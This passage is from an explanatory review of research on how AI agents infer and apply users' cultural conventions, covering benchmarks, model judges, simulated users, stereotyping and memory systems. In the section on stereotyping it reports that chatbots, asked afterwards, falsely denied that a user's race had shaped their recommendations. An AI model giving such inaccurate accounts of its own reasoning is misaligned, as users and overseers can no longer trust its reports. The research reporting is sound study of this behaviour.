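The same problem arises when an agent acts instead of answering questions, because a menu of booking times is also a multiple-choice question without a "no preference" option. If 18:00 is listed first, some early bookings may only mean that the agent took the first option. The tester should therefore shuffle the times or have the agent type one in.

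### When a country stands in for a culture

Most tests group people by country, and AlKhamissi and colleagues found several that use even broader groups. One benchmark puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under a single label, and another treats Arabic as the language of one "Middle Eastern culture".

A review of 20 benchmarks identified six flaws: equating countries with cultures, relying on websites whose users are mostly Western and urban, treating a few annotators as representatives of a whole culture, reducing moral judgements to survey scales, assuming that members of a culture agree, and removing the context from a situation. By its count, 19 benchmarks drew on skewed sources and 16 treated annotators as representatives, but only six equated countries with cultures. The last number seems low. For example, it leaves out a benchmark that compares norms in 17 countries. The review is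 a position paper about hand-picked benchmarks, so its counts are judgements and may not be typical of the field.

The assumption that people in a group agree matters most for testing defaults. Several benchmarks treat the annotators' majority answer as correct. In population A, the most popular dinner hour is 19:00, but a benchmark that accepted only that answer would mark 55% of the population wrong. AlKhamissi and colleagues recommend recording disagreement as data. Comparing whole distributions preserves this disagreement automatically, and testers who also record each person's region, age and religion can check whether country was the right grouping.

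They also recommend involving community members in writing the scenarios. This would help with the dinner request, because an outsider might not realise that Friday evening is an awkward time to book in Jerusalem.

### Judges that miss cultural differences

A computer can read a booking time straight from the form, but deciding whether an invitation is too familiar takes judgment, and testers often use an AI model as the judge. Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji (2026), in *CuBEs*, checked how well such judges agree with people in 12 countries. They recruited 60 annotators, five per country, and collected 1,860 labels by having each one read 31 short scenes and decide whether an AI system had shown a certain fault fully, partly or not at all.

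The scenes were based on 11 questions about where a fault begins. In one scene from the Philippines, a user believes in *usog*, a folk explanation for illness. The AI names medical causes first but also helps the user keep a log, and the annotators had to decide whether helping meant endorsing the belief. The majority answer was the same in all 12 countries for only one question. For four questions, the majorities in some countries gave the opposite answer to those in others. For instance, annotators in Pakistan, the Philippines and Nigeria were stricter about stereotypes than the rest.

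The best model judge, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 0.63 for agreement with the human majorities, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect. Gemini 3 Flash scored about the same and matched the majority label 68% of the time. Ayad and colleagues found that the judges tended to give the most common answer everywhere, which made the countries look more alike than they were.

People within a country also disagreed. Their agreement score averaged 0.28, ranging from 0.10 in France to 0.54 in Nigeria. With five annotators who agree so little, replacing one could easily change the majority. Each country's annotators also read localised versions of the scenes, so some of the differences between countries may come from the scenes rather than the readers. The study shows that a single model shouldn't be used to judge what counts as polite everywhere, but it is weaker evidence about what people in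 any one country think.

Ayad and colleagues also tested 13 models in scenarios with and without a cultural setting. On a ten-point scale of political bias, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 8.8 in scenarios that named no culture and 2.7 in scenarios set in 12 countries. A model wrote new scenarios for each setting, and only nine runs had no cultural setting, so the gap may partly reflect easier scenarios. Still, a tester can't assume that an agent's behaviour without cultural cues predicts its behaviour with them.

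A better way to test the tone of an invitation is to show it to people from the guests' community and record how many find it too familiar.

### Simulated users and real ones

Most tests use a simulated user to answer the agent's questions. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The participants asked an agent running on GPT-4o to change or return orders at an online shop. Most groups had about 40 people, and each person did four of 18 tasks.

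Replacing the model that played the user raised the same agent's success rate on the full set of 115 shop tasks from 67% to 76%. The simulated users also used polite words such as "please" or "thank you" in 39% of their turns, compared with 20% for people, and asked questions roughly twice as often.

Seshadri and colleagues measured how well simulated users stand in for real ones by sorting the tasks into six levels of difficulty and averaging the gap between the agent's success rates with simulated and real users. The table shows the results for people aged 18 to 34.

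| Group | Success with real users | Average gap from simulated users, in points |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49% | 13.0 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 41% | 18.9 |
| India | 46% | 18.9 |
| Kenya | 44% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria | 44% | 17.6 |

The differences in the agent's success rate between countries were small enough to be chance. The biggest difference in the data was between speakers of two dialects in the United States, which a test that grouped people only by country would have missed. Among Americans of all ages, the agent succeeded 51% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, a gap too large to be chance. Among those aged 55 and over, the gap was 19 points.

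Part of the gap between simulated and real users comes from how the researchers sorted the tasks. They set each task's difficulty from five runs with a simulated user, so some tasks with no successes probably got that result by chance and would have had a higher success rate in any second trial. This can't explain why the gap was larger for some groups than for others, because every group drew from the same 18 tasks.

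*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found similar problems when it compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on 165 tasks. The simulated users gave more information up front and objected less when things went wrong, and those that rated the agent were often more generous than people. The first two habits would distort a test of defaults, because an agent doesn't have to assume a time if the user volunteers it, and a user who seldom objects may accept a 6:30 table that Inés would have rejected. Simulated users are still useful for large, repeatable comparisons, but testers need real people to find out how many users would have corrected the agent.

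### The nearest existing tests

*iPrefBench* is close to the procedure above because its agents act on a simulated iPhone and its requests deliberately leave out details. Claude Opus 5 completed 92% of the required actions but got everything right for the user in only 48% of the tasks. But all 130 tasks belong to one invented user, so the results can't show whether the agent would serve someone from another country equally well.

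An older test, CASA, addresses culture more directly. In *Evaluating Cultural and Social Awareness of LLM Web Agents*, Qiu, Fabbri and colleagues (2024) wrote online shopping and discussion forum requests that would each break a social norm in one of 17 countries. In one request, the user wants a loudly ticking clock for a friend in China who has just had a baby. Giving a clock there suggests a funeral, and a good agent would point this out.

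Most of the agents noticed the problem less than 10% of the time. The same models did much better as chatbots. GPT-4o, for example, noticed the problem in 57% of the forum requests as a chatbot but in only 8% as an agent. Qiu and colleagues suggest that agents concentrate on the keywords they need for the task and miss the rest. These models are now several generations old, so their results are weak evidence about current agents, but the gap shows why a chat test can't replace a test of actions. GPT-4's score on shopping also rose from 5% to 32% when the prompt included clearer instructions and two examples of culturally sensitive requests.

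Most of CASA tests whether an agent objects to what the user asked for, not what it fills in when the user leaves something out. In one part, though, the user asks for a gift for a new parent without saying what kind, and the shop's page shows only clocks. GPT-4o chose an unsuitable item in 46% of such shopping tasks. But because the page offers nothing suitable, the test can't show what the agent would have picked from a full shop. The requests also name the country, so the agent doesn't have to assume one, and the researchers dropped norms on which people within a country clearly disagreed.

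*WORLDBENCH* (Ranaldi, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents another of these tests, with 1,600 office tasks in seven languages and eight cultures, counting Britain and the United States separately. People from each country helped write and check the tasks, which aren't translations of one another. An agent succeeds only if it completes the task and leaves every unrelated file unchanged. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded 49.2% of the time.

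In one French task, the agent has to calculate a travel allowance for 112 km at €0.38 per km and report it as "42,56", with a decimal comma. An agent that wrote "42.56" would fail even though the amount is right. Ranaldi and colleagues inspected 400 failures and found that the agent had used another country's conventions in 6.8% of the English failures and 21.4% of the failures in other languages. The share was highest in Chinese, at 26.9%. Since agents also failed more often outside English, the gap is wider as a share of all tasks than as a share of failures.

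Each agent's system message describes its user, including where the user lives. When an agent gets a local convention wrong, it is therefore ignoring a locale it was given, so these failures don't show which locale agents would assume if they weren't told. Comparisons between the languages are also uncertain, because each language has its own tasks and each model tried every task only once.

Deleting the location from these descriptions wouldn't make WorldBench a test of defaults, because the files would still reveal the country through their language, names and currency. A tester would have to start with a short request that makes sense in all eight places, such as booking dinner for four, and ask people in each what they would have chosen.

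## Can a model infer a user's conventions from cues, and does it act on them?

WorldBench gave its agents each user's location, but people rarely say where they live when they ask an agent to book a table. The agent has to infer their background from cues and then choose an hour, a currency or a tone that suits it. In experiments that measure these two steps separately, models are much better at inferring the background than at acting on it.

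### Two steps in one formula

Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, write the two steps as a sum:

P(y|X) = Σ_B P(y|X,B) P(B|X)

Here X is the conversation so far, y is a possible answer, and B is a possible background, in this case the user's country. P(B|X) is the probability that the user comes from country B, given the conversation. P(y|X,B) is the probability that y is the right answer for a user from that country. Multiplying the two for each country and adding up the results gives the overall probability of y.

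Suppose Tom sends a photo of a thermometer with both Celsius and Fahrenheit scales and asks what the temperature is. From a phone number earlier in the chat, the agent estimates an 80% chance that he is American and a 20% chance that he is British. If 98% of Americans and 5% of Britons want Fahrenheit, the probability that Tom wants it is 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.05, or about 79%, so the agent should answer in Fahrenheit. If the two countries were equally likely, the probability would be about 52%, and the agent would do better to give both temperatures.

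The formula describes how a model's answers should change if it uses what it infers, whether or not it shows the arithmetic. A model can fail by misjudging where Tom lives, or by recognising that he is American and answering in Celsius anyway.

### From a phone number to a unit

To separate these failures, Miao and colleagues built CAPRI, a set of 4,992 short English conversations about 172 images. The users come from Brazil, China, France, India, Iran, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Britain and the United States. In 3,672 of the conversations, the user asks for a temperature, distance, speed, room size or price, so the right unit depends on the user's country. Each conversation has six versions, one for each level of cue. The table shows a conversation about a thermometer with a user from France.

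| Level | What the model sees |
|---|---|
| Question only | "What is the temperature of the thermometer?" |
| Neutral | A customer-service chat with neutral wording where the cues would be |
| One cue | The user gives the name Antoine, then asks the question |
| Two cues | The user also gives the phone number 06 12 34 56 78, then asks |
| Full chat | The same two cues in the complete conversation |
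| Explicit | The neutral chat with "I am from France" added |

Other conversations use a postcode, a newspaper, a date format or the local mains voltage as cues. To check that the cues were clear enough, the researchers asked people who had lived in each country to play the chatbot. These people chose the right unit 91% of the time, but they had just answered warm-up questions about celebrities from that country, so the figure doesn't measure how well someone would do without a reminder. They were right on only 75% of the American conversations that the researchers mixed in as a check.

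The models had two tasks, naming the user's country and answering the question. Without cues, they almost never named the right country. One cue raised their accuracy to about 80%, and with two cues they were nearly always right. They chose the right unit 30% to 60% of the time without cues, because a guess from the image is often correct. That accuracy improved much more slowly as cues were added, and it still lagged behind their accuracy on the country when they had both cues. Stating the country narrowed the gap for every model family except Llama.

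A model that always answered in metric units and dollars would be right in about 74% of the conversations, because most of the ten countries use metric units. Without cues, the models' unit scores were well below that. The prompt also told the models to suit the answer to the user's "preference and cultural background", an instruction that few real users would give.

Letting the models reason freely before answering improved their choice of unit. Telling them to reason step by step, starting with the user's background, improved it further, and the overall gain was large. With this instruction, the best model in each family scored at least as well on choosing the unit as on naming the country, while smaller models still scored lower on the unit. Miao and colleagues found explicit links between the user's background and the choice of unit in 93% of the step-by-step reasoning written by Gemma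 4 31B, but in only 3% of that written by the smallest Gemma 4 model.

None of the models tested were leading ones. The open models had at most 32 billion parameters, and the only commercial one, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, is a light version for quick replies. Since larger size and reasoning both narrowed the gap, a leading model that reasons before it answers would probably do better, but CAPRI's results don't show by how much. Developers who use a smaller model to keep an agent fast and cheap can't count on that improvement. An inexpensive fix for them is to add a line to the system prompt telling the agent to work out the user's background first.

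### An American who uses metric units

When the models saw only the question, their most common reply to "Where is the user from?" was that they didn't know. Those that named a country usually named the United States. Qwen3-VL 32B named it 94% of the time, while the smaller 8B version gave no guess. The prompt asked for an answer of the form "The user is from [nation]", which may have led some models to name a country.

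Even without cues, the models' choice of units didn't follow from the country they named. If they had acted on this prior, they would have answered mostly in feet, miles and degrees Fahrenheit. They answered mostly in metric units but gave prices in dollars, which Gemini did every time. That combination is wrong for all ten countries in the test, though it would be right for Ecuador.

How often each unit appears in text explains only part of this. In a large collection of web text, Miao and colleagues found 113 million mentions of "USD", about twice as many as for all the other currencies in the test combined. That fits the dollar prices, but imperial units made up about 70% of the mentions of speed, and metric and imperial units of area were about equally common, so frequency alone wouldn't produce a general preference for metric.

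Writing in the user's own language made the model less likely to give prices in dollars, but didn't stop it from doing so. When the researchers translated 63 price conversations into Korean, French and Portuguese for users from South Korea, France and Brazil, Qwen3-VL 32B easily identified the country. It still gave the price in dollars 29% of the time when it saw only the question, and 5% of the time with both cues. This was a small trial of one model on one kind of question, but it suggests that Inés could write to an agent in Spanish and still get a budget in dollars.

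### When cues move every country the same way

In the remaining 1,320 conversations, a model chooses between words with no official definition. It describes the time on a clock as "morning", "noon", "afternoon", "evening" or "night", or the eggs in a basket as "few", "some", "half", "most" or "almost all". Because there is no right answer, the researchers measured how often the model gave different answers for different countries. It did so more often with more cues, which could be a sign of cultural adaptation.

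In its answers for ten clock times between 11 a.m. and 8 p.m., Gemini seems to have responded more to the presence of a cue than to what the cue implied about the user. Adding one cue changed an answer from "evening" to "night" for nine of the ten countries, all except South Korea. Adding the second cue moved the boundary between noon and afternoon for seven. Shwartz's earlier survey found that people in Brazil and the United States differ by hours on when night starts, so the boundaries should have moved differently for those two countries if Gemini had been drawing on local usage.

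Miao and colleagues also measured how often a country's cues changed a model's answer from the one it gave in the neutral chat. A low figure could mean that the model's prior already resembled that country's conventions, or that the model ignored the cue. For Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, "I am from China" changed 1.5% of answers and "I am from the US" changed 3.8%. The researchers suggest that some priors lean towards the developer's country, but each of these figures has a margin of error of about 4.3 points, so the difference could easily be chance.

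In one example, Qwen was shown a clock on a building and answered "morning". It gave the same answer to a Chinese user who mentioned table tennis, but switched to "afternoon" for an American who mentioned basketball. The clock had Roman numerals, and its face couldn't show whether it was morning or afternoon, so Qwen may have been guessing the time of day rather than interpreting the word as an American would.

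### Saying where the user lives

Other models, languages and questions show a similar gap between the knowledge a model has and what it uses. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of pumpkins, which are usually green in Japan. GPT-4o answered orange when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, but green when asked about pumpkins in Japan.

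Seven models answered questions with two options, one American and one local, such as which of two names is more likely "here". The explicit–implicit localisation gap is a model's accuracy when the question is in English and begins with a statement such as "I live in Turkey", minus its accuracy when the same question is in Turkish and names no country. The gap was usually more than 10 percentage points and reached 68 for Aya 8B in Bengali. It was smaller in larger models, falling from 35 points in Gemma 2 9B to 22 in Gemma 2 27B. On questions about cities, Gemma 2 9B chose the local option 43% of the time when no country was named, slightly below chance, and every time when one was.

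These models are now old. The measure also changes both the language and the context, so a model that reads Bengali poorly will have a larger gap for that reason alone. Without cultural context, GPT-4o declined to answer 64% of the city questions and 32% of the name questions. Declining counts as a failure on a test with two options, but it would be better than guessing for an agent about to book something.

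Putting a single local word, such as the name of a dish or a currency, before the question greatly reduced the gap. This seems to conflict with CAPRI, where one cue was enough for the model to identify the country but not to use the right unit. The format may explain the difference. A Turkish word can easily lead a model to pick the Turkish option when it has two to choose from, whereas in CAPRI the model had to produce the unit itself. An agent choosing from a list of local restaurants may therefore need less help than one writing an invitation from scratch.

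Naming the country can make a model's answers to open-ended requests more alike and more stereotypical. The researchers had five models write stories from 24 prompts, 30 times each, and measured how similar the stories were on a scale where 1 means identical. When the prompt named the country, similarity rose from 0.337 to 0.368 for Gemma 2 9B and from 0.317 to 0.324 for GPT-4o, though the GPT-4o increase could be chance. A model judge also rated the stories as more stereotypical when the country was named, but nobody from the cultures concerned checked this. An agent that tells a model "the user is Spanish" before asking for dinner ideas might therefore be more likely to get tapas than something Inés would like.

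Veselovsky and colleagues tried to avoid this loss of variety by changing the model's internal state instead of the prompt. They recorded Gemma's internal activity on questions with and without "I live in Turkey", took the average difference, and added it while the model answered other questions. This method, called steering, raised the share of local answers for Turkey from 56% to 70%. Naming the country in the prompt raised it to 91%, but steering kept most of the variety that stories had with the original prompts. Steering also requires access to the model's internals, which developers who rent a commercial model don't have.

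### Knowledge that is easier to reach in the local language

Inés could also try writing in Spanish. Whether this helps depends on both how well the model handles Spanish and what it knows about Spain, and a test score normally mixes the two. *The Masked Advantage* (Zhang, Fei and colleagues, 2026) separated them by testing about 80 models in 13 languages on multiple-choice questions, some of which needed local knowledge while the others had nothing to do with any culture. Each question appeared in both English and the local language.

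They estimated a model's ability θ from the formula P(correct) = σ(θ − b), where b is the difficulty of the question and σ turns the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. They then calculated three gaps:

- The global gap is ability in the local language minus ability in English on questions unrelated to culture.
- The local gap is the same difference on questions about the local culture.
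- The knowledge gap is the local gap minus the global gap.

The global gap averaged −0.79 and was never positive. With a gap of that size, a model with a 50% chance of answering a question correctly in English would have about a 31% chance in the local language. The local gap was mixed. In Telugu and Nepali, which have the least text online of the 13 languages, the global gap averaged −1.22 and the local gap −0.27. The models did worse in these languages than in English even on local questions, but by much less than on global ones. The difference between the two gaps, 0.95, is the knowledge gap.

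The knowledge gap was positive in 98% of model-language combinations. Stronger models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, have less trouble with other languages, so they usually answered local questions better in the local language even before any adjustment. Similarly, GPT-4o handled *taarof* much better in Persian than in English.

Translation could account for some of the advantage. If translation makes questions harder, it would lower the local-language scores on the questions unrelated to culture, which came from a translated test. It would also lower the English scores on the local questions, which were originally in the local language and which a model translated into English. Both effects would widen the knowledge gap. Native speakers removed poor translations of the local questions, which should limit the problem.

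The local questions also began by naming the country. Zhang and colleagues therefore show that the right language can help a model recall local facts, but not that a model will apply those facts to a user who hasn't mentioned a country.

### What a name triggers

An agent usually knows its user's name, since bookings require one. Pawar, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Presumed Cultural Identity*, tested what models infer from a first name alone. They began each conversation with "My name is" and one of 900 popular names from 30 countries, then asked for suggestions about food, clothing and traditions. A model judge, which matched human labels on 95% of a sample, decided whether each reply favoured a particular culture.

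Even without a name, the replies favoured some cultures, most often Japan's and India's. Pawar and colleagues subtracted this default to isolate the effect of the name. Korean and Russian names had the largest effect in Llama 3.1 8B, raising the share of replies that favoured the matching culture by 40 to 50 percentage points. Irish, Brazilian and Filipino names had little effect, and sometimes made suggestions from the matching country slightly less common. For clothing, names raised the average share of replies that favoured a given culture from 7.1% to 12.1%. A few names accounted for much of the effect.

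Many names are used in several countries, but models tended to favour one or two of them. For Maria, 11.5% of replies favoured Mexico, 9.1% the United States and 9.0% Italy, compared with 4.7% for Spain and 0.8% for Portugal. For Mark, 10.1% favoured the United States and 1.0% Canada. A Portuguese user named Maria would get Mexican suggestions far more often than Portuguese ones, although most replies to her wouldn't favour any culture.

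Names are also an unreliable substitute for other cues in a test. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of conveying a user's age, gender or race, including names, direct statements and earlier conversations, across seven models. The average answers were similar, but the differences between groups depended on the type of cue, so a test that used only names could reach a different conclusion from one that used real chat histories. Direct statements had stronger effects than subtler cues. The study covered demographic groups rather than countries, but a test of whether an agent adapts to Spaniards should still use more than one kind of cue.

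### Stereotyping the user, or serving them

The main objection to inferring users' conventions from cues is that it stereotypes people. A user who asks about Mexican food may not be from Mexico, and even one who is may want a steak at six. In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) studied higher-stakes requests. They sent seven chatbots about 120,000 requests for advice on American universities or on neighbourhoods in New York, Los Angeles and Chicago. Some requests stated the user's race, some only hinted at it through dialect or a mention of something like a community organisation, and some gave no indication.

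When users stated their race, the chatbots recommended places where more people of that race live or study. Mentioning organisations or activities associated with a race had a smaller but consistent effect, and dialect had little. For users who said they were Black, the neighbourhoods that Llama 3.1 70B suggested contained only 7.8% of the three cities' Black residents, compared with more than half for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Neighbourhoods missing from a list are harder for users to notice than a temperature in the wrong unit, which they can correct at a glance.

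Asking the chatbot afterwards didn't reveal that race had influenced its suggestions. When Gemini told Black users that race had played no part, the neighbourhoods it had suggested were 17.8% Black on average, compared with 11.3% for users who gave no hint of their race. When the hint was indirect, models acknowledged the influence of race in at most 7.7% of cases.

The same experiment gives the best reply to the objection. White users got much the same advice whether or not they mentioned their race, because the advice for a user of unknown race already resembled the advice for a White user. Other users had to reveal more about themselves to get recommendations that matched them as closely. *LUCid* found a similar Western default for location. In the formula, an agent that ignores cues still sums over B but uses its prior for P(B|X), so it treats every user as the kind of person its training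 made most likely.

A weakness of this reply is that Kantharuban and colleagues measured how well the advice matched users' demographics, not whether anyone liked it. A Black student may not want a university chosen for its share of Black students. The experiment shows that the default advice resembles the advice for one group, but it doesn't show that closer matching would please the others.

*Alignment by Stereotyping* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether knowing a user's background helps a model predict that user's answers. The study gave seven models profiles of 1,000 World Values Survey respondents, with details such as age, education and continent. The profiles improved predictions for five of the models. GPT-5.1's average correlation with people's real answers rose from 0.584 to 0.613, a small gain that fits how little such details reveal about one person's values. But for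 81% of the people, GPT-5.1's answers were closer to the typical answers of their demographic group than the person's own answers were. By chance, that figure would be about 50%.

Zhong and colleagues call this stereotyping, but some of it is unavoidable. A forecaster who knew only the profile would make the smallest errors by predicting close to the group's average, which would score badly on this measure. When GPT-5.1 saw a conversation with the user instead of a profile, its answers became less typical of the group, and the figure fell to 32%. But the correlation between its answers and people's real answers also fell, to between 0.539 and 0.574, which is lower than with no information about the user.

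The formula shows how a reasonable guess differs from a stereotype. Suppose a user's name makes it 60% likely that they come from the first of the two invented countries, where 70% of people want an early dinner, and 40% likely that they come from the second, where 20% do. The probability that this user wants an early table is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 50%, so the name gives the agent no reason to prefer either time. An agent that stereotypes treats both the 60% and the 70% as 100%. It assumes that the user is from the first country and that everyone there wants an early dinner, so it books 6:30.

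For units and currencies, the second number is close to 1, because nearly everyone in France uses Celsius and euros. The objection has little force there, and an agent that ignores a French phone number gives worse service. For food, tone or where to live, both numbers are well below 1, so a weak cue such as a name should change the agent's choice very little.

A model can override what the user has said, which neither side would defend. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) simulated 14,000 conversations with three small open models. In some, users stated their gender, race, age or class and then discussed topics associated with another group. In one, a user said he was male and talked about designing clothes, and Gemma 2 9B came to treat him as a woman. All three models made this kind of mistake about gender. An agent that did the same with food might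 keep suggesting tapas after Inés told it she was tired of them.

Developers can reduce such inference by intervening on the model's internals. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) traced the effect of cues such as a mention of Kwanzaa to particular layers and suppressed it there. But a model that no longer responds to cues falls back on its prior, which again raises the problem of whose habits it assumes.

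Pawar et al. and Kantharuban et al. both want models to disclose when they adapt an answer to the user's apparent identity. The chatbots' denials about race suggest that an agent can't reliably report which cue influenced it. But it can still report the value it chose, and Inés can tell that 6:30 p.m. is too early without knowing whether the agent based it on her name, her English or no cue at all.

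## Does remembering the user remove the mismatch?

If Inés corrects a 6:30 booking once, she shouldn't have to correct the next one. Many assistants now have a memory, a store of notes or past conversations they can draw on when a request leaves something out. A fact from Inés herself should be a better guide than a guess based on her name or her country's average. In tests, though, agents with a memory often do little better than agents without one.

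### From a stored note to a booking

To turn something Inés once said into a default, an agent has to record it, retrieve it at the right moment, judge whether it applies this time, and act on it. The table shows how each step could fail when she asks for dinner for four on Friday and her friend Yusuf is one of the guests.

| Step | Failure |
|---|---|
| Record | In March, Inés moved a lunch because Yusuf was fasting for Ramadan. The agent saved the new time but not the reason. |
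| Retrieve | The agent saved the reason in its notes about the calendar. For the dinner it searches only its notes about restaurants, and books a place known for its pork. |
| Judge | It finds a note that Inés ate no meat in January and books a vegan restaurant, though she gave up meat for that month only. |
| Act | It finds a note that she likes to eat at 9:30 and enters 7 p.m. anyway. |

If each of the four steps worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, all four would work only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴).

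### Facts that don't resemble the request

Rereading months of conversation takes a model a lot of computation, so most memory systems search past conversations instead. They convert each conversation and the new request into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then retrieve the conversations whose numbers are closest to the request's. This works well if Inés once talked about sushi and now wants sushi, but it works badly for recalling Yusuf's fast, because a conversation about moving a lunch doesn't resemble a request for a restaurant.

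*LUCid* tests this weakness with 1,936 requests, such as one for nacho toppings. The best answer to each depends on the user's religion, location, age, health, field of work or preferred style of communication. The user never mentions this in the request, but past conversations on other topics reveal it. The researchers chose the revealing conversations that least resembled the request and hid them among others that resembled it closely.

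With 200 conversations to search, the best system had a revealing conversation among its top five results for 27% of the requests. For the 895 requests that depended on age, location or religion, the best system succeeded 3% of the time and a plain search of whole conversations 0.7%. Picking five conversations at random would have succeeded about 2.5% of the time. The researchers designed the test to defeat this kind of search, and a real user's history would probably mention their city many times. But religion and location are the facts that matter most for cultural defaults, and people often reveal them while talking about something else.

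Giving the models history from every conversation didn't help much either. Four models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, gave suitable replies 46% of the time with no history and 52% of the time with a shortened version of the user's side of all 50 conversations. The table shows their results when the researchers narrowed down the history.

| What the model received | All requests | Location | Religion | Communication style |
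|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the request | 46% | 10% | 25% | 40% |
| The revealing conversations | 76% | 83% | 55% | 77% |
| The fact itself | 95% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 93% |

With no user history, the models scored 10% for location because they defaulted to Western answers, and they didn't mention that the answer depended on where the user lived. The scoring is a little strict, since a reply that covered several countries equally would probably have counted as a miss. The bottom row is encouraging for developers, because a plain note such as "lives in Seoul" nearly always produced a reply that fitted the place.

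However, a plain note isn't always enough. When the models were told that the user was a teenager, they recommended only suitable films in 23% to 55% of cases, depending on the model. All the users in *LUCid* are invented.

### Recording what the user said, or what it implies

An agent can also retrieve the right notes but fail to make sense of them. In one example, a user who had repeatedly rejected Penfolds wine asked for a bottle without naming a brand. Ordinary memory systems gave the agents fragments, such as past purchases and a bad review, and the agents ordered the wrong wine or none at all.

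*HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model to write down beliefs about the user instead. Each belief has a claim, the evidence for it, the situations it covers, and whether it still holds. For the wine order, the model wrote that the user likes mid-priced, layered reds and rejects Penfolds, and the agent placed the same order as it did with the user's true profile. The model also reads the new request and leaves out beliefs that aren't relevant to it. In a dinner example, it passes on the user's bland diet and the address of the hospital where the user works late, but not a vegetarian preference that concerns the user's partner.

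The researchers compared this memory with others on 771 delivery, in-store and travel tasks. They ran each task four times, with a language model playing the user. The table shows some of the results for an agent based on Qwen3.5.

| What the agent had | Succeeded at least once | Succeeded all four times |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 20% | 2% |
| A summary of the history | 61% | 7% |
| Belief records | 56% | 13% |
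| The full history | 59% | 13% |
| The user's true preferences | 59% | 12% |

Any memory was much better than none. The belief records worked about as well as the full history and were far shorter. In a separate test of question answering, they took up roughly 500 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 32,000 for the full history. A correct list of the user's preferences wasn't enough. The agent given one still failed at least once on 88% of the tasks (bottom row), and a DeepSeek agent did so on 84%. Lu and colleagues suggest that such a list probably lacks the exact choices a particular order needs.

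The format of the beliefs seems to matter less than choosing what to include. On 5,000 multiple-choice questions, adding fields for evidence, situation and status improved accuracy by less than two percentage points over plain bullet points. Hiding the new request from the model that wrote the memory lowered accuracy by about 14 points. Lu and colleagues haven't yet tested their system on scheduling or writing emails, which make up much of the dinner request.

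### Preferences that should stay out of it

Remembering a preference can make an answer worse if the agent applies it to an unrelated request. Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, distinguish three ways to treat a stored preference. The agent can ignore it, let it support the answer alongside more general suggestions, or let it dominate. They tested four models on 953 pairs, each consisting of a request and a preference. The table gives their examples for a holiday meal and the share of each type of preference that people and models classified correctly.

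| Stored preference | Right treatment | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eats fast food on weekdays | Ignore | 86% | 6% to 38% |
| Likes spicy food | Support | 100% | 34% to 84% |
| Is vegetarian | Dominate | 98% | 24% to 96% |

The models did worst at ignoring irrelevant preferences, even though the prompt told them to judge whether each preference applied. GPT-5 ignored an irrelevant preference only 12% of the time. When there were several preferences to judge at once, people got all of them right for 73% of the requests, and the models for 2% to 6%. The researchers had removed a few pairs on which people's answers didn't match the answer key, which slightly raises the human scores but can't explain gaps this large.

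Feng and colleagues also conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences, but their data are mixed. GPT-5 did worst when given several irrelevant preferences, but the smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, did worst when given only one.

The proposed remedy resembles Grice's account of conversation. The model predicts how the user would have worded the request if they had wanted the preference applied, and compares this with what they wrote. Someone who wanted a spicy holiday meal might well have said so. But a vegetarian may leave out their diet because the assistant already has it stored, so the model also estimates how plausible each interpretation is given the stored preferences.

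The researchers tried this on failures from a large commercial assistant, making it one of the few tests of memory based on real use. The share of requests in which the model handled every preference correctly rose from 48% to 73%, according to a model judge. Only reminding the model to check whether preferences applied lowered the share to 13%. A developer who notices that an agent keeps suggesting tapas to Inés might try such a reminder first and make the problem worse.

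### At work and at home

Users also have preferences about how an agent should help them, such as whether it may send a message without approval, and these can differ between settings. Inés might let her agent answer suppliers on its own but want to see every message to her family before it goes out.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bother Me Again?*, tested whether agents learn such preferences from a user's reactions. A language model played four users based on characters from the American sitcoms *The Big Bang Theory* and *The Office*, with names and workplaces changed so that agents couldn't recognise them. Each user had 14 kinds of preference, including tone, length of replies and how the agent should ask for missing information, with one setting for work and one for private life. The two settings differed in about a third of cases. Over 99 sessions covering four months, users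 never stated their preferences but complained about what the agent did or went along with it. Five of each user's settings changed during that time.

The table shows how often agents then chose the right setting, averaged over four models.

| Memory | Right setting | Right at both work and home, where the two differ | Right before and after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 22% | 11% |
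| Three systems that search stored notes or messages | 50% | 20% to 22% | 11% to 15% |
| A text file that the agent reads in full | 59% | 14% | 25% |
| The researchers state the right setting | 99% | nearly 100% | 98% |

Random choices would be right 45% of the time, so searching four months of experience added almost nothing. The searches usually returned what the user and the agent had worked on, not how the user had wanted it done. In one case, all three systems had stored a user's objection to an unprompted reminder, but their searches didn't return it, and the agent went on to send unprompted messages.

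The text file helped agents keep up with changes but did not help them separate work from private life. One user wanted to deal with one topic at a time in private matters. This preference went into the file as a general rule, and the agent applied it at work, where the user wanted all topics organised in a single reply. The drop from 22% to 14% is based on only 18 pairs of settings, so it may be due to chance, but the file clearly didn't help agents keep the two apart.

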